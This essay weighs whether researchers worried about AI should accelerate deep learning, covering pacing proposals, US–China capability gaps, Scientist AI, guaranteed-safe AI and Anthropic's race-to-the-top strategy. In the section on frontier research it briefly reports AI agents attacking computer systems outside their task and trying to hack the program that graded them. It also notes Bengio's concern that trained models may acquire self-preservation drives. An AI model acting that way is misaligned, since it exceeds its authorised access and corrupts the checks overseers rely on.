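# Should researchers accelerate deep learning if it is the only path to the frontier?

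## The question and the argument for accelerating

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how fast their field should move. Some who think it is moving dangerously fast still work at the companies that build the most capable systems. They argue that somebody else will build such systems anyway, and that only people who work on them can make them safe. If this argument is sound, people who fear fast progress should contribute to it.

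A company faces this choice whenever it has finished one model and could start on the next. Suppose a group of researchers can train a system more capable than any before it. They doubt that anyone understands present systems well enough to go further, but they expect two or three competitors to train something similar within months, perhaps with less care. Training the system would add to the pace of development they fear. If they hold back, they may lose the money, staff and public attention that a leading company gets, and their competitors will still train a similar system.

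Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced a version of this choice in autumn 2026. It delayed pretraining, the long and costly first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably a system does what people intend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a very substantial delay in so close a race. StanislavKrym (2026) reposted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. In the same essay, Amodei opposed a general halt, calling stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely.

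### Deep learning, the frontier and speed

Today's leading AI systems are built with deep learning, which means training large neural networks on data. Results improve as computing power, data and methods improve. A neural network is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers don't program the resulting skills directly, and those skills are hard to identify from the weights, which is one reason people worry about what such a system will do.

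The networks are very large. The Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.AI, has designed its next flagship with roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Few can afford the computing power to train a network of that size. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as Zhipu AI and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined, based on figures in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

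The frontier means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more. Safety research is meant to make them do what people intend and to prevent serious harm from them. These definitions classify research by its purpose, which can differ from its effects. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product.

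Four words for speed need keeping apart:

- Accelerating means making the frontier advance sooner than it otherwise would.
- Keeping pace means staying level with the leaders without trying to push the frontier forward.
- Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the frontier advances, without stopping.
- A pause is a halt to work that advances the frontier, for a fixed time or until some condition is met.

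Whether a laboratory accelerates deep learning depends on what would have happened without it. If a rival would have reached the same point on the same day, the laboratory has accelerated nothing, however hard it worked. A laboratory that only wants to keep pace can still accelerate the field without meaning to, if the leader hurries because it fears the competition.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that training and technical progress continue, but companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. A pause goes further and stops some work. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a test finds any, the developer stops, other developers stop related work, and all of them resume only after reaching certain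 safety thresholds.

By these definitions, Anthropic's six-week delay was a small instance of pacing, despite the headline on LessWrong. One company postponed one training run while others could keep advancing the frontier. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) after some earlier slowdowns that temporary changes of pace were a good first step but the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

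### Who is at the frontier

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are the leaders in late 2026. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts America's three leading companies with dozens of strong Chinese laboratories, whose ranking keeps changing. In the passage that StanislavKrym reposted, Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

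A public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers provides a partial check for the American companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives March ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. These work like chess ratings, so the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53 times in 100. The ratings measure how much people like the answers, which may hide larger differences on long or difficult tasks, and they can't be converted into a lead in months. Still, they are consistent with the companies being close together.

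The distance to China is better documented. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) takes the leading models whose weights anyone can download and counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, a score an earlier Claude had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag depends on the date chosen because it grows until the next release. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. Raschka counts only publicly available models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

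Most other estimates are longer. On Epoch AI's own capabilities index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The lag also depends on which skills are tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months in general ability for the first part of 2026, but six to seven months in cyber skills in October. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that when British and American government evaluators had an earlier Kimi model attack a simulated company network, it completed an average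 of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

A lag in months also depends on both the difference in ability and the speed of the leader, so a rival can seem closer in time when the frontier speeds up, even if the difference in ability stays the same. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the American policy organisation SCSP, cites scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index. At the 14 points a year that Epoch measured for the frontier after reasoning models appeared in September 2024, this five-point gap equals about four months. In Epoch's figures for early 2026, eight points correspond to four months, and at that rate the same gap equals ten weeks.

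Recent estimates range from about three to eight months, so Amodei's figure for China is accurate if one reads it as an upper limit. These estimates may soon grow. The Business Times reported in November that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule, partly because American companies had got better at preventing distillation, the training of a model on a more capable model's answers. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to increase from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad, which a new American rule restricts.

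### The argument in five premises

Few people state the case for accelerating in full. Spelled out, it needs five premises.

1. The most capable AI comes only from deep learning at scale.
2. Making AI safe, or influencing how companies build it, requires working at the frontier.
3. The frontier advances almost as fast without any one group.
4. Moving faster does not add more risk than it removes.
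5. What is right for each group taken singly is right for all of them together.

Therefore the research community should accelerate.

If some other method could produce equally capable systems that people understood better, the worried researchers could work on that and leave deep learning to others. The premise that deep learning is the only path to the frontier rules out this option.

Amodei gives a technical reason and a political reason for needing to be at the frontier. The technical reason is that he thinks researchers can learn far more about alignment risks from today's models than from those of 2023. He compares studying these risks in the 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The political reason is what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the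 companies they turned down. He reports in the November essay that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He adds that this works best for the company in the lead, but works to some extent for others.

Premise 3 is about how much one group's work speeds up the field. If competitors are a few months behind, a group that trains the next model brings it forward by a few months at most, and the closer the race, the smaller the effect. But the word "almost" in the premise allows for some effect, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so the argument also needs premise 4, on risk. People who accept premise 4 point to the diseases that AI might cure sooner, to hostile governments that might otherwise get there first, and to the safety research that better models make possible. One can accept the first three premises without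 accepting the fourth. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, yet he wrote in September that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, in part because AI had begun to help build its successors faster.

Up to this point, the argument concerns one group at a time. At most, it shows that a group with good intentions should go ahead given what everyone else is doing. The conclusion is about the research community, and only premise 5 connects the two. It is also the premise people are least likely to state openly.

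### One researcher, one laboratory, everyone

"Should we accelerate?" can be a question about a person's career, a company's next training run, or what all the companies should do jointly. People switch between these questions, but premise 3, which much of the argument depends on, changes with how many people or companies "we" includes.

If a researcher declines an offer from a frontier company, the company will probably hire the next candidate, and the next model will come out at about the same time. If she accepts, she can study systems that outsiders can't, and she gets some say in how her employer treats those systems. Unless she is exceptionally talented, she has almost no effect on the speed of the field, so the argument may well hold for her. She can also take the job without liking the race. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking the US government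 to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing (Willison, 2026).

A laboratory's decision matters more. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley put rough numbers on Anthropic's position. Suppose the company thinks things have an 80% chance of going right if it moves quickly, but only 60% if a competitor does. Then stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome, because it leaves the race to the competitors. The 80% assumes that Anthropic gets there first. With three evenly matched companies, it would do so one time in three, so the chance of a good outcome if it stays in the race is the average of 80, 60 and 60, or about 67%. That is still better than the 60% it would get by dropping out, so the argument for going ahead holds, but by a smaller margin.

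Now suppose each of the three companies makes this calculation about itself and concludes that it should race. At most one of them can be right about being the safest. Suppose also that if all three slowed down together, the chance of a good outcome would be 85%, whoever finished first. (The figure is invented, but any figure above 67% would lead to the same conclusion.) Every company would prefer that by its own estimate, but none can bring it about alone. If each would keep racing even when the others slowed down, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each company has reasoned soundly about its own choice, but it doesn't follow that racing is a sound decision for the three as a group.

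The reason is that whether the frontier advances anyway, and how soon, depends on how many developers stop together. When one researcher leaves, colleagues carry on, and when one laboratory stops, its rivals are perhaps a few months behind. If all the American companies stopped at once, the nearest competitors would be Chinese, and on the estimates above they would need roughly three to eight months to catch up. They might well need longer. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that part of China's capability comes from the United States, through routes including distillation, smuggled chips and espionage, so today's gap is a poor guide to the gap during an American slowdown. If every company in the world stopped, nobody would be left to advance the frontier, and premise 3 would not apply.

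People disagree about how many would have to join a slowdown. Amodei's September plan starts with giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic could do alone. Next come limits on the rate of progress, which need companies and governments in democratic countries to act together, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to reach a deal with China. He would resume only if that failed and China's leaders seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

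## Whether deep learning is the only path to the frontier

Premise 1 holds that the most capable AI comes only from deep learning at scale. That could mean three things:

- In principle, no other method can produce systems as capable.
- At present, no other method comes close.
- In practice, no other method can attract the money, chips and people it would need to catch up.

We can test whether deep learning is the only path today by comparing the best current systems. The claim that it is the only practical path is a forecast about budgets and hardware. The claim that no other path is possible even in principle is the hardest to support, because it covers methods that nobody has invented yet. The human brain also casts some doubt on that claim because, although it is a network that learns, it needs far less text than a language model and probably learns by a different procedure.

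The argument for accelerating doesn't require deep learning to be the only path in principle. If a better method exists but nobody will fund it for twenty years, researchers who want to influence the first very capable systems still have to work on deep learning.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known historical case for the premise is *The Bitter Lesson*, in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and found that general methods able to use ever more computing power had beaten methods that relied on human knowledge of the subject. In 1997, a chess program defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to build in human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning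 from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced features that researchers had designed by hand.

Sutton also explains why researchers keep making this mistake. During a typical short project, computing power seems fixed, and adding human knowledge brings a quick improvement. Over a longer period, computing gets much cheaper, but the built-in knowledge makes the system more complicated and less able to benefit from the additional computing power. Its progress levels off, and a simpler method overtakes it.

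Some of these victories did not come from deep learning. The chess program won by search, and the early winners in speech recognition used hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that deep learning later displaced. Sutton credits search and learning in general. A new method that used computing power better than neural networks do would fit his lesson and refute premise 1 in principle.

Sutton's essay is more of a problem for alternatives that rely on designing a system's knowledge by hand. Researchers who worry about deep learning would like systems that people understand, and this is an obvious way to get them. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are far too complex for it. A few examples chosen in hindsight can't prove that the approach will always fail, but anyone who proposes it should explain why it would work this time.

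The claim about the present is much easier to support. Claude Fable 5.2, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, the leading models in the December comparison above, are all large neural networks. Chinese companies have the strongest reason to look for an alternative because they are short of computing power, yet Zhipu AI's next flagship is another very large neural network. If a method that needed less computing power were nearly as good, a company in that position would probably be using it.

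### The hardware lottery

A method can win without being the best one possible. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, while better ideas look like failures. Deep learning is a plausible example. Neural networks need a huge number of simple multiplications, and graphics chips, developed for video games, can do many at once. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) identifies AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, as the point when deep learning began to benefit from this hardware.

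Once a method sells, manufacturers design chips for it, which makes other methods relatively slower and more expensive to try. *Beyond Moore's Law* applies this to the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. Chips that suit Transformers could lead the field to neglect text diffusion, in which a model starts with noise and refines a whole passage step by step. But text diffusion models are neural networks too, so a critic can expect something better to replace the Transformer and still accept premise 1.

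Hooker's argument weakens the claim that deep learning is the only path in principle, but strengthens the claim that it is the only path in practice. If deep learning won partly because it suited the available hardware, the lack of a good rival today is weak evidence that none could exist, though the argument doesn't show that one does. The same specialised hardware also makes it harder for any rival to catch up. As a possible way out, *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms and software for new kinds of chip before these are widely available, and so create a market for them. That could work over many years, but it is less help to someone who expects very dangerous systems soon.

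### Scientist AI

Among the safer designs that researchers have proposed, Scientist AI has the most prominent backer, Yoshua Bengio. He is a pioneer of deep learning and won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He and his colleagues set out the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and in June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

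He thinks today's training gives models goals nobody chose. Pretraining teaches them to imitate human writing, and they may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for the effects of their answers, such as pleasing the person who rates them. Scientist AI is meant to avoid both problems by training a model, the Predictor, only to estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

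The training data would be much the same text that companies use now, with different labels. As LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains, measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of computer programs are labelled as facts. Nearly everything else is labelled as a "communication act", a record that somebody said something. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the Predictor receives the fact that they wrote it and has to explain why. During training it must also estimate the probability that the Earth is flat. This gives it practice at separating what is true from what people say, and users can later ask it directly whether a claim is true.

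The Predictor's training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement deserves given some starting assumptions and all the data. The training signal may depend only on how well the Predictor accounts for a fixed set of past data, and never on what happens after somebody uses its answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call this requirement consequence-invariance in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers, but training doesn't push it to bring those effects about.

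Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It converts each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold that people have set. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that giving the user that figure would cause harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1% (a figure invented here), releasing it would raise the log-odds by about 3.7, and any sensible threshold would block it.

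Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of this:

*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

The paper groups all the Predictors that training might produce by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that *R* is probably tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that all fit together, which random errors rarely do, and that *C* is probably small because nothing in training rewards harm.

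The inequality is sound if its conditions hold, so the question is whether *C* and *R* are small. The paper gives reasons to think they are, but no measurements from a trained system. It acknowledges that consequence-invariance is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior", meaning from a system's answers alone. It does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that use the Predictor. It also specifies what data labelling must achieve without giving a finished algorithm for it.

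Scientist AI is a form of deep learning. In an interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, Bengio described the Predictor as a neural network that learns by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights, and said that only the training objective and the treatment of the data had to change. It also uses the same hardware. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, had donated computing resources. Given Hooker's argument, this looks like a practical strength, because an approach that fits existing chips and software has a much better chance of catching up than one that needs its own.

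Bengio's approach still has far to go. Its mathematical guarantees apply only to a model that LawZero trains from scratch, which at full scale would cost billions of dollars. Training an existing model further, or fine-tuning it, is much cheaper but loses the guarantees. By April LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists. In September LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, which should pay for a convincing demonstration but not a frontier model. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, says the first working products should arrive in 2027. They will start as guardrails that check the actions of other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini. In The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, a LawZero employee said that "maybe at the end" there would be a wholly new model to rival ChatGPT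 or Claude.

Nobody knows yet whether a full version of Scientist AI would be as capable as today's leading models. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, raised an old worry that a system that only predicts will learn less than one that can act and run experiments. Bengio replied that the Predictor could estimate which experiment would be most informative, and an agent built around it could run that experiment, subject to the guardrail. He expects Scientist AI to be more capable than current models because it has to reason in explicit steps and look for causes. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would surely invest in a method that gave them an advantage. Bengio answered that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to what they already do, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. The paper came out in July, so companies have had little time to respond. Wiblin also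 reports that critics think the approach would be less solid in practice than in theory and might arrive too late to matter.

### Proofs and proof checkers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets a different standard, that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee requires three components. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave and what effects its actions could have. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it won't, assuming the world model is right. For software that controls a lift, the specification might be that the lift never moves with its doors open, and the world model would cover the motor, the doors and the sensors.

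This definition doesn't restrict how developers build the AI itself. It could be a neural network, as long as the verifier can establish what the network will do or restrict it to provably safe actions. So guaranteed safe AI requires evidence that a system is safe, and deep learning could in principle meet that requirement.

Bengio objects that a proof needs a specification, a formula that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise, and he considers it essentially impossible to write one for matters that involve people and society. Scientist AI uses descriptions of harm in ordinary language instead, and accepts a very small probability of failure. His objection barely applies to the lift, whose specification is easy to write, and the 2024 paper requires only a world model detailed enough for the system's intended use. But frontier systems are general, so people use the same model to write code,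 give medical advice and draft political speeches, and no existing specification covers all of these uses.

Proof checkers already offer certainty in a smaller area. A program such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. When a neural network proposes a proof and Lean accepts it, mathematicians can rely on the proof without understanding the network. They still have to check that the formal statement says what they meant, and the proof is no evidence of how the network will behave on other tasks. This method also depends on deep learning, because the neural network does the creative work. Bengio says that frontier companies now train their models on formally verified proofs and on the outputs of computer programs.

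### MIRI's attempt at another foundation

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in California, tried to replace deep learning. It had concentrated since 2013 on the theory of what an intelligent agent is. From 2017 to 2020, according to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI prioritised a more engineering-heavy programme. Nate Soares, its executive director at the time, wanted new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. The researchers also hoped to find parts of thinking that could be "very transparent as cognition", so that people could see how a system reached its conclusions.

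MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports that this project had "largely failed". Soares meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, still had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. They also expected very capable AI to arrive before work at that pace could affect how others built it, so they preferred to look for a more promising plan. Some colleagues kept trying to rescue the project.

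One such failure is weak evidence about what is possible in principle. MIRI had a total budget of about $7.4 million in 2020 and kept most of the research private, so outsiders could not check it or build on it. The episode is better evidence for the claim about practice. A group with an unusually strong motive to find another route gave up after about four years, partly because it thought deep learning would get there first.

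### What would follow if the premise were true

If premise 1 is true in all three senses, anyone who wants to build the most capable AI must use deep learning. It doesn't follow that anyone must build the most capable AI, or build it soon.

If deep learning is the only path to the frontier, that can be a reason to go more slowly. If no better-understood method is coming, safety depends on understanding deep learning itself, and faster progress at the frontier leaves less time for that. Researchers also wouldn't have to train models the way companies do today, since Scientist AI is deep learning with a different objective.

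Bengio has chosen to work on deep learning without joining the race. In October, Bengio (2026) published an open letter to AI researchers, including those he had trained. Its headline urged people who put safety first to leave frontier companies. Amodei also wants AI to be safe, but he disagrees with Bengio about premise 2, the need to work at the frontier.

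## Whether making AI safe requires working at the frontier

People who want safety-minded researchers at the frontier usually have one of three reasons: some dangers and remedies may appear only in the strongest models, a leading company may set an example that its rivals copy, or governments and the public may listen to that company's leaders when they wouldn't listen to outsiders. Researchers need access to a model to study it, but a company has to build and sell one to set an example for the industry.

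### What researchers need the strongest models for

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) was the first full statement of the research case. The company granted that safety research might in principle get by with small models. It didn't think this was true in practice, because large models differ from small ones in kind and can change suddenly as they grow. It gave four more specific reasons:

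- The most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples were Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposite sides of a question for a judge.
- Researchers need to know how problems and remedies change as models grow.
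- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models can produce convincing evidence of it.

Events in 2026 support the claim that some serious problems appear only in more capable models. In April, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had seen. Later, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Amodei, agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. The models of 2023 couldn't have done this. But people studied these dangers without building the models themselves. AISI tests models that companies have trained, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier systems, investigated the OpenAI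 incident.

The claim about methods has held up less well, because a model that counted as large in 2023 is ordinary now. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone has been able to download since August 2025, scores 141, and Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 152. A university group with enough hardware can therefore test Constitutional AI or debate on better models than the public could use when Anthropic made its argument.

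Results from small models can also carry over to large ones. *Position* (2025), a paper on transparency rules for AI companies, cites two studies from that year, one by Oozeer and colleagues in industry and one by Lee and colleagues at universities. In both, researchers designed safety measures on smaller models and transferred them to larger ones. Somebody still has to test such a measure on the strongest model, because it can work at every size tested and fail at the next. This requires access to that model at the end of a project, but perhaps not during most of it.

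Outsiders can directly study some serious dangers on open-weight models. In October, Epoch AI reported an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before users receive them, which gives attackers clues about the flaws being repaired. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

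How long outsiders have to wait for a comparable model depends on the skill and the test. By the estimates given earlier, open-weight models are about four months behind in general ability and six to seven months behind in cyber skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that AISI puts the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The longer estimate is probably more reliable, because developers can't train on private questions.

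Most such estimates also leave out the time a model spends inside the company before release. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February and said in October that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. Outsiders who needed the weights of such a model therefore started about eight months after Anthropic's own staff.

An eight-month lag behind the frontier is a serious handicap for someone who expects catastrophe within a year or two and wants to find each new problem before it causes harm. The lag matters less for research on problems that existing models have. In his September essay, Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, researchers can still learn a great deal from a model that is eight months old.

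Large models have not yet produced the convincing evidence of danger that Anthropic hoped for. In a February review of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) described the problem in biology. Its models had enough biological knowledge to pass most tests that the company could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, in part because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had all the access it needed, but rapid progress at the frontier hindered the research.

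### The race to the top

Competition tempts companies to cut corners. Amodei's "race to the top" is meant to use competition to spread good practice instead. A company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and market pressure then pushes its rivals to adopt it. In the November essay, Amodei says that the idea does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruiting. If candidates keep telling a rival that they turned it down because of a practice at Anthropic, the rival has a commercial reason to match the practice, even if its managers care little about safety. He says customers and the media sometimes create the same pressure. In recruiting, the pressure works only if rivals badly want these candidates and adopting the practice would hurt them less than losing the candidates.

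The mechanism also depends on candidates being sincere. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues that Anthropic hires people who fit its culture, so candidates have a motive to praise the practice whether or not it affected their decision. Rivals may then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz still likes the mechanism and thinks its effects are usually good.

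The best evidence that rivals copy Anthropic is the spread of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if its models passed certain levels of capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Eleven other companies have now done so, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Some companies also use programs similar to Anthropic's classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, and some of the 11 companies may have acted because of those laws. The early response from OpenAI and Google DeepMind is therefore stronger evidence than the total, though even they might have written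 such policies without Anthropic, probably later.

Other practices have spread less well, and customers sometimes favor less cautious companies. Constantin reports that Amodei told critics in October that rivals sometimes sell against Anthropic by pointing to its strict biological safeguards. In those cases, the company's caution is a commercial disadvantage. Makers of open-weight models have also copied the leaders' capabilities faster than their protections, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

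Anthropic had expected that when a model reached a dangerous level, it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. In February it admitted that this had mostly failed, because it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened its case. It also concluded that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone, so it rewrote the policy to separate what it would do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI thinks honesty about these constraints is better than promises the company won't keep, but worries that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

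Good practice doesn't always start with the leader. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) points out that OpenAI announced a safety framework for the whole life of a frontier model on November 18, before Amodei's November essay appeared. It also notes that Amodei credits OpenAI in the essay with assessing the risks of internal training and deployment since the summer. OpenAI's own proposal for limits may therefore not have been copied from Amodei, even though it was published a few hours after his essay.

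### Leading or following

Amodei sees "a real tension" in being ahead, which strengthens a company's example but also accelerates the field. He grants in a footnote that a company that is behind can still influence others by example, though less powerfully. He thinks Anthropic's record over six years justifies the strategy despite many mistakes.

Mowshowitz draws the opposite conclusion from the same admissions. He argues that Anthropic's lead encourages rivals to adopt better safety practices, but also to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If a company can achieve much of the safety benefit from second place, or while tied for first, it has little reason to encourage more racing by taking the lead. He also thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate, so bringing every company up to Anthropic's level would not be worth much if it sped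 up the race.

Settling this requires knowing how much influence a company loses by following and how much it speeds up the field by leading, and Amodei doesn't estimate either. The Responsible Scaling Policy supports Mowshowitz's position on influence. When Anthropic published it in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model, so Anthropic's most widely copied practice began to spread while the company was behind. This single case shows that a company can set an example without being first, as long as its rivals take it seriously, but not how much faster the practice would have spread from a leader.

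Wanting to lead may also change what a company is willing to do for safety. Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026, argues in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that this happened there. He writes that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing it forward as desirable. He thinks the company's good intentions helped cause this. If employees believe that Anthropic will do more good than its rivals, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and they find it easier to justify compromising on safety.

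The 2023 essay fits the early part of this account. In it, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research rather than release it to the public, and begun to release Claude only after the gap to the best public models had narrowed. Claude led the field in 2026, but Anthropic has also given up part of its lead for safety. Amodei says that it kept Mythos-class models from general release from February to June, until it had stronger protections against cyberattacks, and that it "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Such decisions suggest that the company will not always put its competitive position first. They are weaker evidence that it has avoided speeding up the field, because rivals can respond to a model they know about before the public can use it.

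Zarkesh argues that pressure from Anthropic may have led OpenAI and Google to focus more on using AI to build its own successors, and that distillation of Anthropic's models may have sped up Chinese development. *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026) summarises his letter in Chinese. These are one former employee's judgements, and he also credits the company with important alignment research and real spending on safety.

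### A hearing from governments and the public

A company that builds the most capable models knows things that lawmakers need to know, and its success makes them listen. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critique (CA23, 2026), calls the company's overall strategy deeply flawed but acknowledges that commercial success is useful for influencing policy. Amodei counts Anthropic's role in California's safety law, SB 53, among its costly decisions. Results came more slowly in Washington. Anthropic wrote in February that talk of safety had yet to gain real traction at the federal level, but by November Amodei reported that a White House accord recommended outside evaluators for the industry.

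Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He objects that Amodei's company is winning that competition and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. Even if Amodei's concern is sincere, a leading company that advises governments has an obvious interest in which limits they choose and when those limits take effect.

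Anthropic's influence on AI legislation can help or harm, depending on what the company asks for. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the company's draft AI bill, which leaked in October, stronger than the main bill before Congress in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden a lot of state law. In a November essay, Amodei instead argued that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and Mowshowitz strongly agreed.

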